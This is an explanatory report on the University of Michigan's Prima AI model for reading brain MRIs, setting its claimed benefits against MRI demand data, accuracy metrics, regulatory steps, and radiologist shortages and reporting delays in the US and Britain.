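# Rising MRI Demand and the Prospects for Deploying the University of Michigan's Prima Model

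## Prima and the case its makers gave for it

Prima is an artificial intelligence model that reads brain scans made by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), suggests diagnoses and scores how urgent each case is. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues built it from the records of the university's health system, Michigan Medicine. They described it in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 6 February 2026. They built it because worldwide demand for MRI keeps rising and the doctors who interpret the scans are struggling to keep up. Whether Prima or a similar model will ease that pressure in American hospitals depends partly on clinical studies, federal authorization and the work of fitting new software into a hospital.

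### From scan to report

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to make pictures of soft tissue. In the brain, it can show tumors, strokes, bleeding, infection and inflammation, often in more detail than a CT scan, which uses X-rays.

*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Prima paper, reproduces a sample report on a patient with a new headache. In such a case, a family doctor, an emergency physician or a neurologist examines the patient, orders a brain MRI and writes a line giving the reason, known as the indication. A technologist then runs the scanner through several sequences, each a series of images taken with settings that make certain tissues or lesions stand out. Fluid looks bright on a T2-weighted sequence, for example, while a diffusion-weighted sequence is good at showing a fresh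 stroke. For some sequences the technologist first injects a contrast agent, which brightens many tumors. All the sequences from one examination make up an MRI study. The preprint's totals for Michigan's archive work out at about 25 sequences and 1,600 image slices per study.

The scanner sends the study to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays medical images. There it joins a worklist, the queue of studies waiting for a radiologist. Radiologists are physicians who specialize in interpreting medical images, and neuroradiologists specialize further in the brain and spine. The radiologist opens the study, compares it with any earlier scans and dictates a report. In the sample case, the report begins with the indication (new-onset headache) and the technique (a 1.5-tesla scanner, a brain tumor protocol). Next come the findings, mainly a mass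 that takes up contrast unevenly. The report ends with the impression, a summary of the most important findings, which here is a mass of 3 by 4 centimeters.

The doctor who ordered the scan receives the report and decides what to do next. The doctor would normally call a neurosurgeon about a mass like this one, but would look for another cause of the headache if the scan were clean. Turnaround time is the time from the end of the scan until the final report is available. While the study waits in the worklist, possibly nobody knows about the mass, and the study may sit behind many normal ones unless someone has marked the order as urgent.

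### What Prima takes in and gives out

Prima takes in every sequence of a brain MRI study and, in its fuller version, the patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan. It returns a score for each of 52 diagnoses, a priority score that could reorder the worklist, and a suggestion about which kind of neurologist or neurosurgeon should see the patient. A separate analysis can mark the parts of the image that most influenced a given prediction. Lyu and colleagues report a processing time of under three seconds on a single graphics processor. Prima does not write radiology reports. Lyu and colleagues list automated report writing, open-ended diagnosis and answering questions about images as future work.

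Prima is both a vision-language model and a foundation model. A vision-language model learns from images and text together. Prima learned from MRI studies paired with the reports radiologists had already written about them, so the team did not have to label more than 220,000 studies by hand. A foundation model learns from broad data and then serves as a base for many tasks. Prima's diagnoses, priority scores and referral suggestions all come from small add-on classifiers that share one image-reading core.

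### What the university said in February 2026

The university announced the paper with an article by Noah Fromson, *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds*. In it, Hollon said that rising global demand for MRI "places significant strain on our physicians and health systems", and that the model "has potential to reduce burden by improving diagnosis and treatment with fast, accurate information". He compared Prima with the AI tools that help people draft emails, saying that it "aims to be a co-pilot for interpreting medical imaging studies". Vikas Gulani, a co-author of the paper and chair of the radiology department, said that "innovative technologies are needed to improve access to radiology services", both at large health systems with growing volume and at rural hospitals with limited resources. Yiwei Lyu, co-first author and a doctoral student in computer science,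 called accuracy paramount but added that "quick turnaround times are critical for timely diagnosis and improved outcomes".

Hollon's claim about demand and strain can be checked against scan counts and staffing figures. Lyu and colleagues report that the number of MRIs in the University of Michigan's PACS archive doubled about every six years over two decades. *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*, the entry for Prima in the university's catalog of available inventions, restates this as global demand doubling about every six years, but one referral center's archive cannot support a worldwide rate.

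Gulani described a need without claiming that Prima meets it. Lyu went further in a second comment, saying that "our results show how Prima can improve workflows and streamline clinical care". The results don't support that claim. The one-year test ran offline on records from routine care, so it measured how well Prima's scores matched radiologists' reports, not whether anyone worked faster or any patient got a report sooner. Good scores are a reason to try the software in a real worklist, but that trial would still have to show the benefit.

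The co-pilot comparison is modest. It implies that a radiologist still reads every study and signs every report, so any time saved has to come from a better order in the queue or a quicker reading of each case. The comparison also matters for regulation, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medical devices, regulates a device according to its intended use. This is the maker's formal statement of what the device does, for whom, and who will use it. The Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *An AI Model That Can Read and Diagnose a Brain MRI in Seconds* (2026) likewise describes a clinical support tool. Hollon's other comparison, "ChatGPT for medical imaging", fits less well, since Prima returns a fixed set of scores and cannot hold a conversation.

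In Fromson's article, researchers say the technology "could transform neuroimaging at health systems across the United States", but Fromson also writes that "the research is in its initial stage of evaluation". A hospital deciding whether to install the software should go by the second statement, because it describes the evidence so far rather than what might happen. Lyu and colleagues likewise write that their study addresses only the initial phase of a proposed certification pathway for general-purpose medical AI. The pathway's phases are modeled on a physician's training, and the initial one checks baseline competence.

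Murphy's *AI accurately reads brain MRIs in seconds*, a report for the trade outlet Radiology Business, repeated the speed, the demand argument and the top accuracy figure but left out the caution about the stage of the research. Literature for clinicians has been more guarded. Currents' *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation*, written for specialists in neurocritical care, suggests that automatic alerts may be most useful off-hours or in hospitals with limited radiology coverage. It also names variation in MRI protocols, image quality and scanner makers as a major constraint. Both points may apply to a small rural hospital, which could have the most to gain from Prima but also scan its patients rather differently from Ann Arbor. Michigan's archive does, however, include studies from many outside centers.

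### Rollout plans since the announcement

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a rollout timetable, FDA submission, licensee or company for Prima. An FDA submission could still be pending, because developers do not have to announce one.

The university's catalog lists Prima as technology number 2025-635, with Hollon as the inventor and a contact for inquiries, but mentions no licensee. It files the software under the university's open-source support program. The university also advertises "plug-and-play flexibility" with existing hospital computer systems, which an offline test could not have established. According to the preprint, the code is available under the permissive, open-source MIT license, but the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are available for investigational use only. These terms allow other researchers to test Prima on their own scans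 but do not cover patient care.

The same laboratory introduced a successor, NeuroVFM, in *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025, three months before Prima's formal publication. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) describes a week-long prospective trial of NeuroVFM across the health system, in which reports generated with the model were used to flag studies for urgent review. This trial is closer to live use than anything the team has reported for Prima.

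The newest model, Neuro-VL, followed in November 2026. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*. They trained it on more than 900,000 MRI and CT studies. It writes reports, answers questions and compares a scan with earlier ones, which covers much of what the Prima paper had left for future work. It beat NeuroVFM in all 17 of the team's question-answering comparisons. The evaluations so far are retrospective. A study of clinicians working with Neuro-VL is under way, and the team plans a prospective evaluation but gives no date for it. The license on the code and parameters bars commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to sell the model.

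It therefore seems more likely that if any model from this laboratory reaches American hospitals, it will be a successor to Prima, and that Prima will have served as the demonstration. Evidence about how Prima performs does not automatically carry over to Neuro-VL, and each new version needs its own clinical testing.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Fromson reports that Prima detected neurological conditions "with up to 97.5% accuracy", which means that 97.5% was its best result. The published paper summarizes performance with a different measure, a mean AUC of 92.0% across the 52 diagnoses. As a hypothetical example of what such numbers mean for a radiologist, suppose that software checks 1,000 brain MRI studies for bleeding and that 50 of the patients have it.

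| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the study | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

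Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had bleeding, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the value would fall to about 8%. A model that looks efficient at a referral hospital, where serious disease is common, could burden a community hospital with false flags. Accuracy, the share of all studies that the software gets right, can also mislead. Software that never flagged anything would miss every bleed but still be right about 950 of the 1,000 patients in the table, an accuracy of 95%.

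A model like Prima produces a score, and all of these figures assume that someone has chosen a cut-off above which the software raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but sets off more false alarms. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. In the example, there are 47,500 ways to pair a patient who has bleeding with one who does not, and a model with an AUC of 92% ranks about 43,700 of those pairs correctly. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a radiologist cannot use it alone to predict the number of false alarms, which depends on the cut-off and the patients.

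### From a published model to routine use

Several steps separate a published model from everyday use, and developers do not always take them in the same order. Researchers test the model on patients from institutions that did not supply its training data (external validation). A hospital can run it on live cases without showing clinicians the output (a silent trial), and a reader study can compare clinicians' readings with and without it. A company or other sponsor then has to define the intended use and seek FDA authorization, either by showing equivalence to a device already on the market (the 510(k) route) or by having the agency classify a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device (De Novo). After that, each hospital must connect the software to its PACS and worklist, fund it, and keep checking that it still works on the hospital's own patients.

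## How many MRI scans are done and why the number rises

Hollon's claim that demand for MRI is rising is true of most countries with usable counts, though growth there is slower than in Michigan's own archive. England's scan count has roughly doubled in twelve years. In the United States, Prima's most important market, survey estimates rose until 2019, fell sharply in the pandemic and had not recovered by 2022.

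### The world total

Lyu and colleagues put the world total at about 100 million MRI studies a year, 20% to 30% of them for neurological disease. They cite no source for either figure. They also state that global demand has risen steadily, citing in their preprint a 2017 survey of neuroradiologists' working conditions in the United States and a 2024 article in the bulletin of the American College of Radiology. Neither is an obvious source for a worldwide trend. Fromson gives the yearly total only as "millions".

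The scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare (2025) estimates that more than 300 million MRI examinations are done each year, and that the number is growing by 6% annually and will pass 400 million within five years. The company has an interest in describing a large and growing market, but the lower figure of 100 million is also doubtful. The United States and England together account for about 40 million scans a year, which would leave only 60 million for the rest of the world, including China, Japan and Germany.

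The number of machines offers another rough check. *How many MRI machines are there?*, a page from an online MRI textbook, gives a guess of 50,000 worldwide. At 100 million studies a year, each machine would scan five to six patients every day of the year, which seems low for a hospital scanner. At 300 million, it would scan 16 a day, which seems high for a world average. The true figure may lie in between. Different counting rules could also explain part of the gap, since a brain scan and a spine scan at the same appointment can count as one examination or two.

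The figure for the neurological share looks more reliable. Brain scans made up 21% of the MRIs that the National Health Service (NHS) recorded in England in 2024/25, and that 21% excludes spine scans.

### Michigan's archive against national counts

A quantity that doubles every six years grows by about 12% a year (2^(1/6) − 1) and increases tenfold over two decades. The size of Prima's dataset fits this rate. The test year contained 29,435 studies, so at 12% annual growth the previous twenty years would have contained about 217,000. The training set, which covers roughly that period, has 221,147.

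The doubling is therefore a fair description of the archive, but an archive at a referral hospital can grow much faster than the number of scans in the population. Lyu and colleagues included everyone treated at or referred to the health system and its affiliated hospitals. When a patient arrives in Ann Arbor with a scan from a community hospital, the archive may gain a study without anyone having an extra scan. New affiliates and a stronger reputation for complex cases would also raise the count. Counts for the early years may be low because the hospital was still moving to digital storage. The preprint does not break the growth down by cause.

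England has something closer to a national count. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) shows brain MRIs rising from 472,820 in 2012/13 to 1,034,585 in 2024/25, or 6.7% a year, a doubling time of ten to eleven years. Better reporting accounts for some of the increase, because the data covered 93.6% of organizations in the first year and 98.3% in the last. Measured from 2013/14, when coverage had already reached 97.8%, growth is still 6.3% a year.

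Growth looks slower the following year. According to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026), hospitals carried out 5.04 million MRIs of all kinds between April 2025 and March 2026, up 3.8%, and the monthly figures for brain MRIs add up to a 2.9% rise. These counts are provisional, and coverage had slipped to 93.0% by the last month, so the final growth may be higher. The dataset also seems to miss many NHS scans done by private providers. *Understanding independent diagnostics services*, a publication by the providers' industry body, IHPN, puts these scans at around 4 million of all types in 2025/26, over 2.3 million more than in the official data. IHPN has a stake in that number, but if it is even roughly right, the official MRI totals are too low.

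American figures come from surveys by IMV, a market research firm. An article on the trade site AuntMinnie, *IMV: MR volumes down, but radiology departments remain positive*, gives 42 million procedures in 2019, 27.4 million in 2020 and 34.7 million in 2022. An earlier AuntMinnie article gives 32 million for 2011. In *Diagnostic technologies*, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compares scans per head in Europe and elsewhere. It found that MRI use more than doubled in Korea and Latvia between 2013 and 2023 and rose by around 70% in France.

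| Series | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan archive, brain MRI (Lyu and colleagues) | About two decades | Doubling every 6 years | 12% |
| England, brain MRI (NHS England) | 2012/13 to 2024/25 | 0.47 to 1.03 million | 6.7% |
| England, all MRI (NHS England) | 2012/13 to 2024/25 | 2.35 to 4.86 million | 6.2% |
| France, MRI per head (OECD) | 2013 to 2023 | Up around 70% | 5.4% |
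| EU average, CT, MRI and PET per head (OECD) | 2012 to 2019 | Up over 40% | About 5% |
| United States, all MRI (AuntMinnie) | 2011 to 2019 | 32 to 42 million | 3.5% |
| United States, all MRI (AuntMinnie) | 2011 to 2022 | 32 to 34.7 million | 0.7% |

If brain MRIs increased by 12% a year, a hospital would have more than three times as many to read after a decade, but at 6% it would have 1.8 times as many. The American series is the weakest evidence for steadily rising demand, though it is also the least official and stops in 2022. Hospitals have since become more optimistic. In a later IMV survey, which AuntMinnie also covered, 67% of hospitals with fewer than 200 beds expected their MRI volume to grow in 2025, as did 73% to 85% of larger ones.

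### What pushes the number up

NHS England warns that its data cannot separate the different uses of a test, so the data cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed to the growth in England's MRI scans. Estimates exist for some of the likely causes, but others are supported only by a plausible mechanism.

**Aging** probably explains only a modest part of the rise, though it is the most familiar explanation. In England in 2024/25, people aged 60 or over had 42% of MRIs. Those aged 75 or over had 15% of MRIs but 34% of CT scans, so an older population adds more to CT than to MRI. The population also ages slowly. If the number of people aged 60 or over grew by a fifth and nothing else changed, the number of MRIs would rise by only about 8%, whereas the number in England has doubled.

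**More scanners and faster scans** let hospitals meet requests that would otherwise wait. The OECD reports that scanner numbers have risen rapidly in most member countries over the past few decades. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, in *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (November 2026), credited 125 additional NHS scanners and AI technology with helping to deliver a million extra scans a year. That total includes CT scans as well as MRIs, because the new machines are of both types, though the AI is for MRI, according to ICT&health's *NHS expands cancer scanning capacity with AI and new equipment* (2026). AI that shortens scans also sends more studies to radiologists, which is the opposite of the effect Prima's makers want.

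The number of MRI scans a country does seems to depend on referral habits as well as equipment. Finland had 2.9 MRI units per 100,000 people in 2019, the most in the European Union, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus high on list of CT scanners per capita* (2021). Yet the OECD places Finland near the bottom for combined use of CT, MRI and PET in 2023. Because that ranking combines three types of scan, Finland's MRI use alone may be less unusual.

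Helium shortages can also tighten the supply of MRI scans. Most MRI scanners need about 1,500 liters of liquid helium. Imaging Technology News' *Helium Crisis Presents Potential MRI Challenges* (2026) reports that Iranian missile strikes in March 2026 shut down a Qatari complex that makes roughly 30% of the world's helium. Helium prices doubled, and American distributors began rationing.

**Wider uses** of MRI include heart and whole-body scans, which GE HealthCare expects to grow faster than other MRI scans. Prima cannot read either type, but both take up radiologists' time.

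GE HealthCare also points to new Alzheimer's drugs that clear the protein amyloid from the brain. These drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain, so patients need a brain MRI before treatment and several more in the first months. If, hypothetically, 100,000 Americans started treatment in a year and each had five scans, they would add 500,000 studies. That is 1.4% of the 34.7 million procedures in the 2022 estimate, but it would be 5% to 7% of the neurological ones if those made up 20% to 30% of the total. The drugs could therefore increase the workload of neuroradiologists by a much larger percentage than that of radiology as a whole.

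Repeat scans are routine in cancer and multiple sclerosis, where doctors look for new growth or new patches of inflammation over many years. Prima's training set contains 221,147 studies from over 170,000 patients, so at most about 23% of the studies were repeat scans of someone already in the set. That share seems low for a referral center, although patients may have had other scans elsewhere.

Incidental findings lead to some of these repeat scans. A scan for headaches may reveal a small aneurysm or a cyst that has nothing to do with the pain, and the doctor then orders more scans to check whether it is growing. Neither the English nor the American counts show how often this happens.

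**Ordering habits** are the best-measured cause of the rise. Between 2012/13 and 2024/25, the number of brain MRIs that general practitioners in England ordered directly, without first sending the patient to a specialist, rose from 31,035 to 142,455. This growth accounts for about a fifth of the total increase in brain MRI. It was partly deliberate, because the national cancer strategy aimed to give general practitioners access to the tests they need to find or rule out cancer earlier.

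In the United States, outpatients' share of MRI procedures fell by five percentage points to 66% in the IMV survey for 2024, while the inpatient share rose to 20% and the emergency share to 14%. One year of data does not establish a trend, but if the shift continued, it would strengthen the case for sorting the worklist by urgency, because delays in reading scans matter most for inpatients and emergency patients.

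### Scans that people need but have not had

All of these figures count completed scans, so they leave out people who need a scan but are still waiting or will never get one.

In England, 394,913 people were waiting for an MRI in March 2026, according to a report by the health technology firm Magentus, summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *1.92M patients waiting for NHS diagnostic tests in England*. NHS England provisionally counted 412,255 MRIs that month, so the waiting list was close to a month's work. Healthcare Management reports that the share of patients waiting six weeks or more for an MRI rose from 1% in 2015 to 20% in 2024.

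NHS England's median time from request to MRI scan fell only from 23 days in 2012/13 to 21 days in 2024/25, while the number of scans doubled. The median includes emergency patients and scans planned in advance, so it does not measure the waiting list, but it suggests that requests grew about as fast as capacity. Software that reads finished studies cannot shorten this wait. Adding scanner slots to shorten it could lengthen the queue for radiologists' reports, because each new slot produces another study to read.

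The gap is wider in countries with few machines. In 2019, the United States had almost 14 times as much MRI capacity per head as Mexico, according to Healthcare Business International's *Diagnostic imaging capacity by country*. Within the European Union, Slovakia and Romania had the fewest MRI units per head that year. These comparisons cover only middle-income and high-income countries, and the shortage is likely to be worse in the poorest countries.

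It is unclear how many scanners a country should have. According to the textbook page, a country needs 12 to 15 machines per million people, and Finland has twice that many, but the OECD says there is no general guideline or international benchmark.

Lyu and colleagues make the same case for low- and middle-income countries that Gulani made for rural hospitals. Their argument makes sense for a hospital that has a scanner but nobody trained to interpret brain scans. A region without a scanner first needs the machine, reliable power and technologists to run it, none of which Prima provides.

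### Scans that people may not need

Some of the growth may bring patients little benefit. A Swedish study by Ståhlbrandt and colleagues, cited by the OECD, compared 13,075 MRI and CT examinations with European referral guidance and found that 76% of the MRIs were appropriate. If the same rate held in England, the other 24% would be almost 1.2 million of the 4.86 million MRIs done in 2024/25, more than the whole increase over the previous three years. But the Swedish rate may not apply to England, and a scan that falls outside the guidance can still be useful.

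Imaging use also varies widely between places with similar patients. The OECD cites an analysis of Norway that found nearly 50% geographical variation in outpatient imaging of muscles and joints, the chest, the abdomen and blood vessels in 2019. Illness alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large within one country, but the comparison doesn't show whether the high-use areas scan too much or the low-use areas too little.

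Ordering fewer scans is therefore an alternative to reading them faster. The OECD reports that Belgian health authorities are building decision rules into the electronic systems doctors use to request scans, to show them whether a scan is necessary and which type would suit the patient best. The authorities also plan to tell the public when a scan is unnecessary, for example for back pain. These measures can fail if doctors ignore the advice or patients insist on a scan, and they do not help people who need a scan and cannot get one. But neuroradiologists read spine scans as well as brain scans, so fewer MRIs for ordinary back pain would leave them more time for the scans Prima is meant to help with.

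## Radiologist numbers, workload and report delays

A finished scan waits until a radiologist has time to read it, and that wait has grown. In 2024, reports for outpatients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, took nearly three times as long as in 2014. Michigan's average report time tripled between 2012 and 2024. Both trends support Hollon's claim about strain, but it is less clear why reports slowed so much and how often the delays harm patients.

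### What limits reading capacity

An American neuroradiologist usually trains for at least ten years: four in medical school, one in general clinical training, four in a radiology residency and at least one in a neuroradiology fellowship. A medical graduate who starts clinical training in 2027 could finish in 2033 at the earliest. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the average length of specialist training at 5.8 years, up from 5.3 in the late 2000s, partly because more trainees work part-time or take time out for research.

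Britain had about 11 applicants for each starting post in radiology training in 2025, compared with 4 in 2013. But hospitals in England must pay half the yearly cost of a training post and don't always take up the posts they are offered. Some newly qualified radiologists struggle to find a job, because 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share in 2024. In the United States, Medicare pays for many residency places, and since 1997 Congress has limited the number it supports.

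Radiologists also cannot always cover for one another. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that a specialist in the digestive system could probably not fully cover for a neuroradiologist. General radiologists read many brain MRIs in community hospitals, but a difficult case may have to wait for a specialist. Lyu and colleagues write that demand for brain MRI exceeds the available neuroradiology services. They cite a 2001 article about missing neuroradiologists, a 2024 article on the radiology workforce as a whole, and a study of who orders scans in emergency departments. None of these appears to be a recent count of neuroradiologists.

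Retirement and part-time work reduce capacity further. The British census forecasts that 21% of consultants, the country's fully trained specialists, will retire within five years. Of the consultants who left the NHS in 2025, 77% were under 60. About 41% of consultants work less than full time, but most of them work close to full-time hours, so capacity would rise by only 9% if everyone worked full time.

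A full-time consultant spends only about 48% of the week reading scans. Meetings where specialists discuss patients took 6.4 hours a week in 2025, up from about 4 in 2015. Cutting them back to the 2015 level would free enough time for about 12% more reading, but the meetings help doctors choose treatments.

At half a second per image, a radiologist would need 13 minutes to view the 1,600 slices in an average Michigan study, before comparing them with earlier scans or dictating the report. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes researchers who list the growing number of images per study among the likely causes of delay.

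Brain MRI competes with other scans, especially emergency CT, for radiologists' time. In England, emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per head stayed stable. One British department head told the college that urgent work often occupies every available radiologist and delays other reports. Prima does not read CT, so it would not reduce that part of the workload.

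### American projections to 2055

The most detailed American forecasts come from two studies published in February 2025 by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which is tied to the American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body. One study covers the supply of radiologists and the other covers the use of imaging. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, uses Medicare enrollment files from 2014 to 2023 to count radiologists and estimate how many leave at each career stage. It estimates the number of new entrants from the results of the national program that matches medical graduates to residencies.

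HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* puts the number of radiologists at 37,482 in 2023. It projects growth to 47,119 by 2055 if the number of residency places stays at its 2024 level, or to 52,591 if it increases. The scenarios for departures come from Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and the range for imaging use comes from Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*.

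| Projection | Change, 2023 to 2055 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, no new residency places after 2024 | +25.7% | 0.7% |
| Radiologists, residency places increase | +40.3% | 1.1% |
| Radiologists, departures stay at post-pandemic rates | +20.9% | 0.6% |
| Radiologists, departures return to pre-pandemic rates | +29.2% | 0.8% |
| Imaging use, depending on the type of scan | +17% to +27% | 0.5% to 0.7% |

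Supply and demand grow at similar rates in most of these scenarios, so Christensen concludes in AuntMinnie's *HPI* that the present shortage will persist unless the country trains more radiologists or performs fewer scans per person. The projections assume this shortage exists and do not estimate its size.

The demand forecast also looks low for MRI. It is based largely on population growth and aging, which probably explain only a modest part of past growth. If American MRI volume grew by 2% a year, well below its pre-pandemic rate, it would be 88% higher by 2055, a far larger increase than in the highest supply scenario. But volume had not recovered from the pandemic by 2022, so even 2% may be too high.

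The forecast of imaging use also depends on insurance. The researchers expect enrollment in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, to grow by 70.7%, and enrollment in traditional Medicare by only 8.9%. People in traditional Medicare have substantially more scans each, so a slower shift to Medicare Advantage would mean more scans to read.

Some radiologists distrust any 30-year forecast of the number of radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025), a review by an expert panel, lends them some support by describing earlier periods when the specialty worried about having too many radiologists, followed by periods of perceived shortage. A head count also doesn't reflect changes in how many studies each radiologist can read, which AI might alter.

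### Britain's estimate of its shortage

Unlike the United States, Britain has a semi-official estimate of its radiologist shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32% of the number it needs, up from 29% the year before. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if current trends continue. Every radiology department in the country answered its survey.

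The number of complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9%. As a result, there were about 10% more complex scans per consultant in 2025 than in 2020. Hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to keep up. The college calculates that this would have paid for 3,033 full-time consultants, more than the shortfall.

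Since August 2023, England has had a target of reporting every scan within four weeks, although the Royal College of Radiologists says hospitals face no penalty for missing it. More than a million scans still missed the target in 2024/25, including nearly half a million complex ones.

The 32% figure depends on the college's judgment of what safe care requires, and the college campaigns for more radiologists. London has 14.1 radiologists per 100,000 people, above the OECD average of 12.8, yet the college still counts a 22% shortfall there. London's hospitals may need more radiologists because they treat many patients from elsewhere, or the college's standard may be demanding. The UK as a whole has 10.3 per 100,000, including trainees. The Neiman count gives about 11 per 100,000 for the United States, excluding trainees, so the two countries' rates are fairly close.

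### Delays at Michigan

Lyu and colleagues report that the average turnaround time for MRI at Michigan rose from about 18 hours in 2012 to over 2.25 days in 2024, and they attribute the increase to growing volume. This explanation is plausible, since the yearly number of studies would have quadrupled over the same period if the archive doubled every six years. However, the fact that volume and turnaround time rose together does not prove that volume caused the delays.

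The comparison runs from the lowest year to the highest, which makes the trend look as steep as possible. The steady year-on-year increase began only in 2019. The 2024 figure probably comes from the test year, which ended in May 2024, because the main training archive closed in May 2023. If so, the figure covers only part of 2024.

The average is also a poor guide to the typical patient's wait here, because a small number of very long waits pull it up. A median would have been more informative. For example, if 90 of 100 studies took 12 hours to report and the other 10 took 18 days, the average would be 2.25 days. Michigan's real distribution may not be that extreme, but it is heavily skewed, with a skewness of 5.25 (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero). Studies that took more than two days account for most of the total time patients spent waiting.

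Patients from sparsely populated areas had 2 to 5 times the odds of a seven-day wait compared with urban patients. If 2% of urban patients waited a week, for example, five times the odds would mean that about 9% of rural patients did. The gap was widest for northwest Michigan and the Upper Peninsula, the remote northern part of the state. Patients scanned on a weekend had about twice the odds of waiting three days or more, and those scanned on holidays also waited longer.

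These comparisons do not adjust for how urgent the scans were. Patients who travel to Ann Arbor from the Upper Peninsula may be more likely than local patients to come for planned specialist appointments, and less likely to arrive through the emergency department. Radiologists read emergency scans first, so some of the rural gap could reflect sensible priorities. The gap would be more worrying if it remained among scans of the same type and urgency.

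Lyu and colleagues also measured the time to the final report. At a teaching hospital, a trainee often writes a preliminary report that a senior radiologist approves later, and a radiologist who sees a fresh bleed normally phones the treating doctor at once. The figures therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how long doctors waited to hear about some of the most dangerous findings. But when an outpatient has a slow-growing tumor, the final report may well be the first anyone hears of it.

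### Delays across the United States

Michigan is one referral center, but national data show a similar increase. The Neiman Institute measured the time between scan and interpretation in outpatient Medicare claims. Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* reports that the average rose from about 2 hours 11 minutes in 2014 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2023. The institute's update, based on 2.9 million studies and covered by Imaging Technology News (2026), found a further 27% increase in 2024, to about six hours, or 177% more than in 2014.

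Turnaround times were largely flat until 2021, and 92% of the increase came between 2022 and 2024. Turnaround times in Michigan began to rise two years earlier, so local factors may have contributed.

MRI turnaround times rose by 278% over the decade but by only 4.5% in 2024, the smallest increase of any type of scan. In AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, the researchers suggest that radiologists may put MRI and CT first because those scans pay more and because cancer and surgery patients often need results before their next appointment. If so, X-ray and ultrasound reports are delayed partly because radiologists read MRI and CT scans first. Some coverage of the update gives the overall increase in 2024 as 33.4%, but that figure is 2024's share of the decade's increase.

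The national average of six hours is far below Michigan's 2.25 days, but the two figures measure different things. The national data cover all common types of scan, including simple X-rays, and the researchers counted calendar days, a limitation Hall (2026) also notes in *Study Finds 33 Percent Increase in Radiology Turnaround Times for Medicare Beneficiaries*. A scan read on the same day counts as zero, even if the wait was ten hours. The 2023 average of 4 hours 37 minutes is 0.19 days, so at least 81% of that year's studies were read on the day of the scan. As at Michigan, a minority of long waits raises the average.

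According to the trade site DOTmed, the national study also excluded inpatients and emergency patients because radiologists usually read their scans first. The study therefore does not measure delays for the patients whom urgent flags are mainly meant to help.

### Too few radiologists, or too few in the right places

Either a shortage of radiologists or a poor distribution of them would produce long waits. To fix a shortage, hospitals need more radiologists, fewer scans or faster reading. If radiologists are in the wrong places or work at the wrong times, hospitals could share the work better among existing staff.

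The British census offers evidence of both a shortage of radiologists and an uneven distribution of them. Even the best-supplied region, southeast Scotland, has a 16% shortfall by the college's standard, so moving radiologists around would not close the gap. The shortfall is 50% in the north of Scotland, and it is 43% at small acute hospitals, compared with 30% at teaching hospitals. The difference between hospitals is growing, because the number of consultants has risen by 4.1% a year at larger hospitals and fallen by 1.4% a year at small and medium ones.

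Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, while the population grew by about 5%. This growth does not suggest a simple shortage of radiologists. The number of medical practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% over the same period, which may have left some communities without a local radiologist, although a large practice can serve many hospitals remotely. PhillyVoice reports that people in lower-income communities waited longer for results.

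Remote reading should make location less important, since a radiologist in Ann Arbor can read a scan from the Upper Peninsula as easily as a local one. British hospitals already send about 24% of their MRIs to outside companies. But the Royal College of Radiologists estimates that three in ten of the health service's consultant radiologists also work part-time for such companies, so hospitals are partly buying extra hours from radiologists the health service already employs. Outsourcing also creates work, such as double-checking outside reports, and 90% of department heads worry about this.

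A shortage of total capacity seems to explain the sharp national rise in average waits since 2022 better than the uneven distribution of radiologists does. Radiologists were unevenly distributed long before then, and their distribution is unlikely to have changed enough in three years to double the average wait. Capacity can run short even while the number of radiologists grows, if the number of scans and the images per scan grow faster. Uneven distribution better explains which patients wait longest, including those at small hospitals and those scanned on weekends.

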